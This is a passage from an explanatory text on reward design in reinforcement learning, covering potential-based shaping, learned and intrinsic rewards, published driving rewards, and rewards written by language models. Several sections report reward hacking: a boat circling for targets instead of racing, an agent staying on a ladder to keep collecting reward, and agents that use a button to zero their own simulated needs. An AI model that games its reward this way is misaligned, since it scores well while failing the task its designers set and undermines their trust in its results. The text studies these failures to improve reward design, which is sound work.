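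The potential-based bonus adds 2 to both returns, so going straight to the goal still has a return 0.9 higher. The bonus also preserves the differences in return between policies in the middle of the ranking, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original.

The cancellation depends on how episodes end. On Russell and Norvig's board, an episode can end at the flag or in the fire. If the designer gives the fire a potential of −1 because it is one square from the flag, episodes that end in the fire keep a leftover term that other episodes do not. Setting the potential to zero at both the flag and the fire avoids this.

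Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Adding a potential-based bonus, adding a constant, and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number are the only changes that never make a worse policy optimal, whatever the environment's transition probabilities. A designer who knows the environment well may still find another bonus that does not do so in that environment.

An ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. In the example, those values are 0.9 at the start, 1 beside the goal and 0 once the run is over. With the bonus included, each correct step has a total reward of 0, while stepping back from the square beside the goal has a reward of −0.19, so the agent could recognize a mistake after one step. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is a guess. In one of the 1999 experiments, moves on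 a grid succeeded about 80% of the time and each step had a reward of −1. The researchers guessed that a state's value was minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, since each attempted move makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, learning was much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based bonuses. Doubling an ordinary bonus can change which policy is best, which cannot happen with a potential-based one.

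### Means and ends

A chess player protects the queen because doing so helps win the game. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the queen's safety as an example of something people value only as a means to an end. In reinforcement learning terms, a position with a safe queen has a high value but no reward of its own. A designer who rewards the agent for being in such positions has confused value with reward.

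*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this mistake can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though the agent collects rewards in places where people are glad to see it. The paper's example has three states, which can be pictured as stages in a prospector's work. The prospector searches for a site, digs for one step with a reward of −1, finds gold, and then searches again. If a search lasts 98 steps on average and the gold gives a reward of 100, a full cycle takes an average of 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step.

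Now suppose the designer, knowing that digging leads to gold, gives a reward of 5 for each step of digging instead of −1. Taking the gold each time earns an average of 1.05 per step under the new reward, because the long searches earn nothing. Digging in the same place forever, without taking the gold, earns 5 per step. The prospector therefore never takes the gold, and by the designer's real standard it loses 1 on every step, the worst possible result here. Any digging reward above about 1.01 has the same effect, although that is only about 1% of the gold's value.

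Marklund and colleagues prove that, if the search is long enough and the gold valuable enough, mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward has this result. They identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the agent cannot return often to the states people really want, and it can stay in, or keep returning to, states that merely lead there. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of the confusion to be too strict for most real problems.

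In an experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, researchers gave an agent a reward that a model had learned from people's judgements. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and the learned reward rose as it climbed. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and prevented it from collecting more reward.

Shaping with the ideal potential also uses the values of states, but it is safe because it rewards changes in value, so an agent that goes back loses the reward it gained. The prospector, by contrast, repeatedly receives the same reward for staying where it is. When the potential equals the value under the best policy, the average shaped reward for an action is its advantage, which is zero for the best action available and negative for any worse one. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bradley Knox and others which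 confirms that using the advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. However, agents in that study did poorly when the reward was only an estimate of the advantage.

### The optimal reward problem

Potential-based shaping protects the designer's ranking of policies. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave up that protection and judged a reward entirely by what an agent does with it. In their framework, the designer has an objective, which they call fitness, that scores an agent's whole life. To test a candidate reward, the designer puts a new agent in an environment drawn at random from some range, lets it learn from that reward, and scores its life by the objective. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest average score. In symbols, it is the r that maximizes

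average of F(h), where h is the history of an agent that learns from r

The agent learns from r and never sees F. It searches for good behaviour during its life, while the designer runs an outer search for a reward that makes the agent's search go well.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners differed from one environment to the next. Eating kept the agent from being hungry for one step and raised its fitness by 1. Drinking did nothing for fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The agents learned by Q-learning over lives of 75,000 steps. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best was:

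| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent in this world is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward penalizes thirst by 0.04, although the designer's objective doesn't include thirst. The best reward based only on hunger, with any two values allowed for hungry and not hungry, did clearly worse. Every reward that beat it penalized thirst, and a penalty of about 0.04 worked best. Some rewards with larger penalties kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents spent so much time on water that they ate too little.

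An agent rewarded only for food has to discover indirectly that water is useful, by passing value estimates back from the food to the water over many trips. The thirst penalty supplies part of that knowledge from the start, which is possible because water is useful in every environment the agent might face. The water is in different corners in different environments, so the agent still has to learn where it is.

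In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes placed in random corners. A box stayed half-open for one step after the agent opened it, and then the food escaped, so the agent had to eat immediately. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 rewards, and the best one for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes for the first half of their lives with nothing to eat, which an observer who saw only that half might have called play. When the food appeared, they began eating at close to their full rate, while agents with the best food-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

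### Agents with limits

All these agents had short lifetimes relative to what they had to learn. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed that a separate reward helps because of limits like this, and tested several such limits.

In the first example, which involves planning, a simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different one. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten. The bird can always see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching and eating the worm can take up to eight. If the worm is too far away to eat within that number of steps, every plan has the same predicted reward of zero, and the bird moves at random.

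Sorg and colleagues added a second reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current square. This made the bird explore the corridors systematically until the worm came within its planning range. In some cases it did at least as well as a bird that planned two steps further ahead using the designer's reward. The benefit was greatest for birds that planned a moderate number of steps ahead. No reward could help a bird with a planning depth of zero, because it did not plan at all. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always plan a path to the worm, and the designer's reward was already the best one.

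They then let the bird plan any number of steps ahead but hid the worm until the bird was on the same square. The bird also could not remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports on the same set-up with shorter lives, so the two columns below are not independent evidence.

| Reward given to the bird | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
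|---|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer's objective) | 1.09 | 0.0000086 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best mixture of eating and less recent actions | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| A bird that remembers where it has looked | not tested | 0.1153 |

The bird whose reward was the designer's objective ate about one worm in its life and did far worse than a bird moving at random. Its model of the world predicted food in places where it had found food before, but the next worm always appeared somewhere else, so the bird got stuck. The best mixture of rewards put a weight of only 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not taken recently. That reward made the bird behave somewhat as if it had a memory, though it could not give it one.

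Two further experiments suggest that such rewards can carry over between environments. In one, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart and kept going in and out of them on the same side. In the other, a fan blew it away from the food. In both, the best reward penalized the bird for entering places where its predictions had been poor, and the bird learned to take the long way round. In the dark environment, this raised the average from 0.0138 worms per step to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best route. In the windy environment, the reward found for the dark squares did nearly as well as the one found for the wind, and so did a version of it with rounded numbers. The two environments were small and similar, and Sorg and colleagues call the result preliminary.

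They conjectured that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward. An unlimited agent that maximizes the designer's objective already behaves as well as any agent could by that standard, so a different reward can only match or worsen its behavior. Bratman and colleagues add that choosing the optimal reward can never hurt if the designer's own objective is among the candidates, because the designer can always choose that objective.

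Potential-based shaping cannot give the hidden-worm bird the help it needs. Singh and colleagues note that such shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, and that further learning gradually removes this effect, but the bird has to keep exploring all its life. Shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, which is of little use to an agent that cannot reach that policy. But a reward chosen to make up for an agent's weakness suits only that agent. If the bird were given a good memory and kept the same reward, it would go on collecting points for unfamiliar actions when it could go straight to the corridor most likely to hold the worm. A designer who improves the agent therefore has to choose the reward again.

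The researchers tested thousands of candidate rewards, but most of these comparisons did not count the effort of finding a good one. Bratman and colleagues asked whether an agent with a fixed amount of computing time should use part of it to improve its own reward. One part of their agent planned, and the other adjusted the planner's reward according to the designer's objective. On a small foraging grid, dividing the time this way worked better when the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, using the designer's reward and planning further ahead worked better. In Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move for one planner, but when both types of agent had the same time per move, the one that learned its reward still played better.

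### Fitness and pleasure

In Singh and colleagues' account of evolution, reproductive success is the designer's objective, and an animal's built-in pleasures and pains are the reward it learns from. An animal that felt pleasure only when its grandchildren were born would get no guidance on what to eat today. The account suggests that animals should be born enjoying things that have been useful almost everywhere, such as food, and should learn local facts, such as where to find it.

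Evolution probably made exploration enjoyable in itself, much as the search over rewards made opening empty boxes worthwhile. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no reward for solving them. In other experiments, hungry rats chose to explore unfamiliar places before eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. Clark Hull's influential theory held that such behaviour had to be a learned means of satisfying basic needs like hunger. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploration also stays rewarding to animals without any further link to food, whereas a learned reward normally fades without one.

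Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. They cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who found that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best by maximizing its expected number of descendants. An agent without that understanding does better if it values eating and sex for their own sake.

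The comparison explains why fitness and pleasure should differ, but it is a weak test of the theory. The simulated agents' fitness was the food they ate, and the researchers found the best rewards by trying every candidate on a list. The facts about monkeys and rats were also known decades before the theory. The theory helps explain why a pleasure can become a poor guide. A reward selected in one range of environments is not guaranteed to work in another, as with a taste for sugar, which suited animals that rarely found any.

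### Rewards learned by gradient

Testing every candidate is possible only when a reward consists of a few numbers. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a neural network as the reward and trained it by a meta-gradient method. A new agent began with a random policy and updated it using only the rewards from the network. The researchers calculated how a small change to the network would have changed those updates and, through them, the agent's score on the real task. They adjusted the network to raise the score over the agent's whole lifetime, and repeated this with many agents. A lifetime could include thousands of updates, too many to trace in full, so they traced a few at a time and used a second network to estimate the rest.

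The reward network takes the agent's entire history as input. In one environment, each agent lived for 200 episodes and had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's life. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and from then on for going straight back to it. A standard curiosity bonus kept rewarding exploration even after the agent had found the goal. In another environment, two objects swapped rewards every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the network began to penalize the agent for choosing the better object, which made the agent's policy less fixed and helped it switch.

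Zheng and colleagues also compared learned rewards with methods that pass on a learned policy. When the task stayed the same, one of these methods, RL², did better because its agents already knew how to move around, while agents with the learned reward started from scratch. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited policies did badly, but the learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went, not which actions it took. The reward also helped agents that had extra diagonal moves and agents that used Q-learning, although the reward network had been trained with an actor–critic method. These experiments used small grid worlds, and the researchers do not claim that a reward is generally the best place to store knowledge.

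Later work led by Junhyuk Oh, one of Zheng's co-authors, searched for the whole rule by which an agent learns, and found one that did better than existing rules on Atari games. Other projects have language models write the reward as a program and improve it over repeated trials. *RDA* (2026) adapts the 2009 definition to this kind of work. The designer gives an instruction, which can be text or video, and the best reward is the one that produces the behaviour with the highest score for following it. The designer no longer has to write the objective as a formula, but has to trust whatever does the scoring.

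Most of these methods lack the guarantee that made potential-based shaping attractive, which is that the best policy stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts methods by what their inventors have proved about them. For example, it lists no such guarantee for a 2020 method that learns how much weight to give a shaping bonus. The evidence that a learned reward is good comes from tests in particular environments.

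Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward on a puzzle that had not been used to select it. The agents had to solve small puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave them four simulated needs, which they could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Metoyer searched over the strengths of these needs using two training puzzles, then added the selected reward to the normal task reward on a third puzzle. Agents with the added reward learned more than agents with the task reward alone, but only 4 of 20 solved the third puzzle reliably. All 20 did so with a reward from Metoyer's earlier work, which gave credit for exploring and, on this puzzle, for picking up keys and opening the locked door, but not for handling other objects or doors.

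Metoyer then returned to one of the training puzzles and gave the agents a new action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The agents earned the extra reward by relieving needs, so this action gave them all of it at once. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than that of agents that had never had the extra reward. The search had not favoured rewards that could withstand such an action, because no agent had had one.

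### Inside or outside the agent

In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent a reward along with the next state. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that the reward belongs inside the agent. Biology gives this view some support, since, as Singh and colleagues point out, an animal finds food in the world but its own brain produces the reward signals. The optimal reward problem also fits this view, because it makes the reward part of the agent's design and leaves only the objective with the designer.

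In their textbook, Sutton and Barto define the agent as only the part that learns and makes decisions, and they place the reward outside it so that the agent cannot simply set its own reward. Singh and colleagues accept this and divide the environment into an external part, which is the world outside the animal, and an internal part, which is everything in the animal except the agent. The internal part includes whatever produces the animal's rewards, so a reward can be inside the animal but outside the agent.

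So part of the disagreement is over what the word "agent" covers, but the textbook's boundary also has a practical purpose. Metoyer's simulated needs were internal in the biological sense, and the agents learned well from them as long as they could relieve those needs only by acting in the puzzle. The new button gave them direct control over the needs that the reward formula measured, though not over the formula itself, and most of the learning was lost.

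## Written rewards that fail to match the task

Metoyer added the button on purpose, to see what agents would do with it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI found an unplanned shortcut while training an agent on the video game *CoastRunners*. Most players understand that the aim is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for completing the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

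OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that, instead of completing the course, circled in an isolated lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course normally. The score did not include progress round the course, which human players care about anyway because they understand that the game is a race.

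### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The score in *CoastRunners* is a **proxy reward**, which stands in for the designer's objective and may diverge from it. Designers use proxies because they are easy to measure and usually rise with progress toward the objective, and OpenAI notes that this often works well. **Reward hacking** means scoring well on a proxy while failing the task.

An agent can also fail through incompetence. A boat that spends the race bumping against the dock makes no progress either, but its score is also low. More training might help this boat, but would only make the boat in the lagoon circle more efficiently. To tell the two failures apart, a designer has to look at both the agent's reward and its behavior.

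DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. On that view, the designer should reward finishing the race and add the targets only as potential-based hints. But this fix requires someone to notice which part of the score is the goal and which part is a hint, and OpenAI's researchers noticed only after watching the boat.

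### Published rewards for self-driving cars

OpenAI took the *CoastRunners* score ready-made. To see how researchers fare when they write the reward themselves, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these in detail, usually by corresponding with the authors, and devised eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Two of the warnings concern outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as passenger comfort, and outcomes that it counts twice, such as damage that appears under both collisions and repair costs. The other six checks gave these results:

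| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two drives in an order that nearly everyone would reverse | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Risk | The reward accepts more danger than people do | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
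| Loopholes | Trained agents have a bad habit that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount, the length of a step or the rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping rewards encouraged habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. These often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The milder loophole was of this kind, with one team reporting that its cars did not take the best line because the reward held them to the centre of the track. A car that gives up safety for lane-keeping reward gains nothing people want, whereas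 a trade-off between two things they do want, such as fuel economy and safety, makes the drive better overall if the designer has weighted them correctly.

The check on risk is to work out how likely a crash must be before staying parked becomes the better choice. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a successful trip has a total reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This reward passes the check on preferences, because staying parked has a higher reward than crashing. But five successful trips make up for one crash, so an agent maximizing this reward would set out whenever its chance of crashing was below one in six. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that allows one crash every 55 km. To set the limit at one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million.

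Knox and colleagues made this calculation for nine published rewards and compared the results with American accident statistics. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable. Their figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves room for a good deal of error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

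Knox and colleagues offer two alternatives to keeping the penalties small, for designers who worry that an agent losing a million points for every crash will soon learn never to move. The designer can start from a driver that is already competent, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true size as the agent improves. In the second case, the small penalty is a temporary training aid, and the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

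Many of the papers also made it hard to tell reward hacking from incompetence. Eight of the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping rewards, and only three of those eight reported how much reward their agents had collected. If an agent in one of the other five crashed often, a reader could not tell whether it had learned badly or had learned what the reward encouraged.

### Reward design by trial and error

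Trial and error is also common outside driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward that way. They then watched 30 people, 17 of them doctoral students, design rewards by trial and error. Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water, where the agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and explained their thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

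A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise specifies this task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of the participants still added something to this reward.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it was also best for the real task. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the participants submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least one layout. The researchers see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

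The main cause was that participants judged each situation on its own. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The agent adds these rewards up over time, so they can favor the wrong behavior even though they rank the individual situations sensibly. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and thirst returns after ten steps on average. On a good trip, the agent walks nine steps at 0.3, eats for ten steps at 1, and walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps at −1. That comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas it could have collected up to 8.4 by staying at the water. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking forever, much as the prospector in the earlier example never stops digging. Most participants (83%) judged situations this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

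Even a reward that expresses the task correctly may work well only with a particular algorithm or discount factor, a problem that Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger during training. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.07 with the original, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. This was partly expected, because the discount factor helps determine which policy a reward favours. But changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by participants, the correlations between the rankings from different pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of those rewards, agents using DDQN, a refinement of DQN, averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger, while agents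 using an actor–critic method averaged about 15,000.

Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of these participants rejected a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

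This result is less damning than it sounds, because the bonus went to the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, so participants had good reason to fit the reward to their algorithm. The harm comes when other researchers use such a reward to compare algorithms, because the comparison then favours whichever algorithm the reward's designer used.

### When two rewards can never disagree

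A designer would like to know in advance that improving a policy by the proxy can never make it worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. A tie under one reward does not count as a disagreement.

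"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because any set of rooms it ranks above another is worth at least as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

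Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean only the attic, on 60% of days, and average 0.6 under both rewards. Another might clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half of them, averaging 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy ranks higher under the proxy, though the owner is much better off with the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every finite environment. Leaving aside rewards that give all policies the same value, two rewards are unhackable across all policies only if they rank every policy identically. As in the two-room example, a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. By randomizing, an agent can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless both values always rise and fall together, some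 small shift raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because the agent can still make small shifts. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there are safe proxies that differ from the true reward.

This is discouraging for a designer who hopes to reward a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without mentioning everything else that people care about. The narrow reward will almost certainly be hackable relative to one that covers everything. But Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements that no agent would run into. For example, a dishwashing reward ranks clean dishes above a solution to climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Experiments are needed to measure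 how often hacking occurs in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that agents hacked them in five.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) raises a different objection. An agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would behave terribly, but the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. Its definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, therefore requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as ordinary human play. Hacking occurs if the best policy for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The boat race probably fits this definition, since human players who get farther round the course presumably hit more targets, while the boat in the lagoon never finishes.

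### A proxy that helps and then harms

A simplified boat race shows how a proxy can look reliable for much of training. Suppose each run lasts 100 seconds, and in each second the boat drifts, races or circles in the lagoon. Drifting earns no points, racing earns 1 point per second and circling earns 1.2. The designer cares only about the seconds spent racing. The agent learns to race first because following the course soon leads it to targets, while circling earns many points only after the agent has learned to time its laps.

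| Stage of training | Drifting | Racing | Circling | Proxy (points) | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Middle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Late | 0 | 50 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

The proxy rises at every stage of training. It matches the true objective exactly until the middle of training, so a designer who checked the agent only up to that point would have good reason to trust the score. After that, the agent gives up the whole race to gain the last 20 points.

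This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) reports the same rise and fall in a wide range of environments and proposes a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. In the table, the best time to stop is the middle stage, but the points column doesn't show this, so a stopping rule needs other information about how far the proxy might be wrong. The fall can also be sudden, as in experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, where the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

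### Measuring agreement with people

A designer can look for disagreements before training by comparing the reward with people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduces a measure for this called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To return to the car, suppose one more option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward agrees with people on five. When there are no ties, the coefficient is

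(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Adding a potential-based bonus to the reward does not change the coefficient, as long as the runs in each pair start the same way.

The measure gives every disagreement the same weight, however serious, so a reward that accepts a crash on every tenth trip can still have a respectable coefficient of 0.67. It also covers only the behaviour that people have ranked. The *CoastRunners* score might have reached a perfect 1 if none of the ranked boat runs had included a lap of the lagoon. The researchers recommend ranking runs that differ widely, and they produced theirs with agents partly trained on different rewards.

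The coefficient helped people choose between rewards. In a study with 11 practitioners, also set in the world of food and water, participants picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they saw the coefficients too. The expert ranking behind those coefficients came from the task's measure of success, so it contained no mistakes. A real expert might rank some runs wrongly, and the researchers acknowledge that the coefficient could then mislead the designer.

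Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for a simulated moon lander, trying to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient, and 20% of the time if not. The size of that gain is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five. The process was also still slow, with 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without. Muslimani and colleagues then trained a model that learns the reward directly from such choices.

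### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write and adjust rewards in place of people. *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards as program code from a description of the task. The system trained an agent on each reward, kept the best, and gave GPT-4 statistics on each part of the reward so it could write an improved batch. Its rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robot tasks and on 15 of 20 in another. Most of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, so GPT-4 was not simply rediscovering the rewards people had written.

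Those statistics did not show how an agent had succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran Eureka on a task that required a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. The humanoid threw the package to the target instead. Their own system, RDA, uses a model that can interpret video. It divides the instruction into subtasks, watches the trained agents, scores each subtask and rewrites the reward code to correct the failures. In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. RDA reported weak hand contact and changed the reward so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were touching it.

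Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. Success is the share of runs that pass the benchmark's own test, and alignment is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour follows the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
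| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the package task, RDA's agents already succeeded every time when their alignment was only 0.30. Further rounds raised alignment to 0.68, which the success rate could not have shown. The comparison with human-written rewards is a little unfair, because Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves, and the people who designed the benchmark's rewards never saw those instructions. But the human-written rewards also did poorly on the benchmark's own test.

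GPT-4.1 rated each policy's alignment from five videos, while RDA's own critic was GPT-5. A search that keeps the reward one model rates highest, and uses a second model to rate the outcome, will miss any fault that both models overlook. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such models are imperfect at fine visual detail. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a complementary approach that uses training diagnostics to flag faults in rewards written by language models.

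Eureka and RDA also automate the trial and error that Booth and colleagues studied. They select rewards by how well a particular algorithm learns from them, so the rewards may overfit to that algorithm. RDA can start each round of training from the previous round's best agent, so a new agent trained from scratch on the final reward might not learn the same behaviour.

Automation therefore moves much of the problem to whoever writes the instruction and judges the outcome. That can be an improvement, since judging is often easier than writing a reward. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study failed to find four numbers that expressed the task in every layout, but any of them could have seen that something was wrong with an agent that never left the water. Judging helps less when the fault is rare, as in the driving rewards. If a car crashes on one trip in a hundred,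 someone who watches videos of five trips has about a 95% chance of seeing no crash.

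## Inferring the task from people

Someone who can tell that a car is driving badly may still be unable to write a reward for driving well, so researchers have looked for ways for agents to learn the reward from people. Such an agent starts with a range of possible rewards and updates how likely each one is to be right, using what people do, choose or write as evidence.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave the usual reason for this approach on the podcast TalkRL. A written reward specifies the best behaviour in every possible situation, and no designer has checked them all, whereas a person giving feedback only has to judge particular situations.

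But people make mistakes, and every method has to assume something about those mistakes. Suppose a program watches somebody cross Russell and Norvig's board and step into the fire. If people never make mistakes, this person wanted to end up there, but if they sometimes do, the person may have wanted the flag and chosen badly. The steps are the same in both cases, so the program cannot infer the person's goal without a prior assumption about how people go wrong.

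### Watching what people do

In **inverse reinforcement learning**, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best available. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose an expert starts on the third square of the bottom row and takes the seven-move route to the flag. A reward of +1 at the flag, −1 at the fire and −0.04 for an ordinary step fits this behaviour. Doubling every number or adding a potential-based bonus gives another reward that fits. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy then has a return of zero, so the expert's policy is tied for best.

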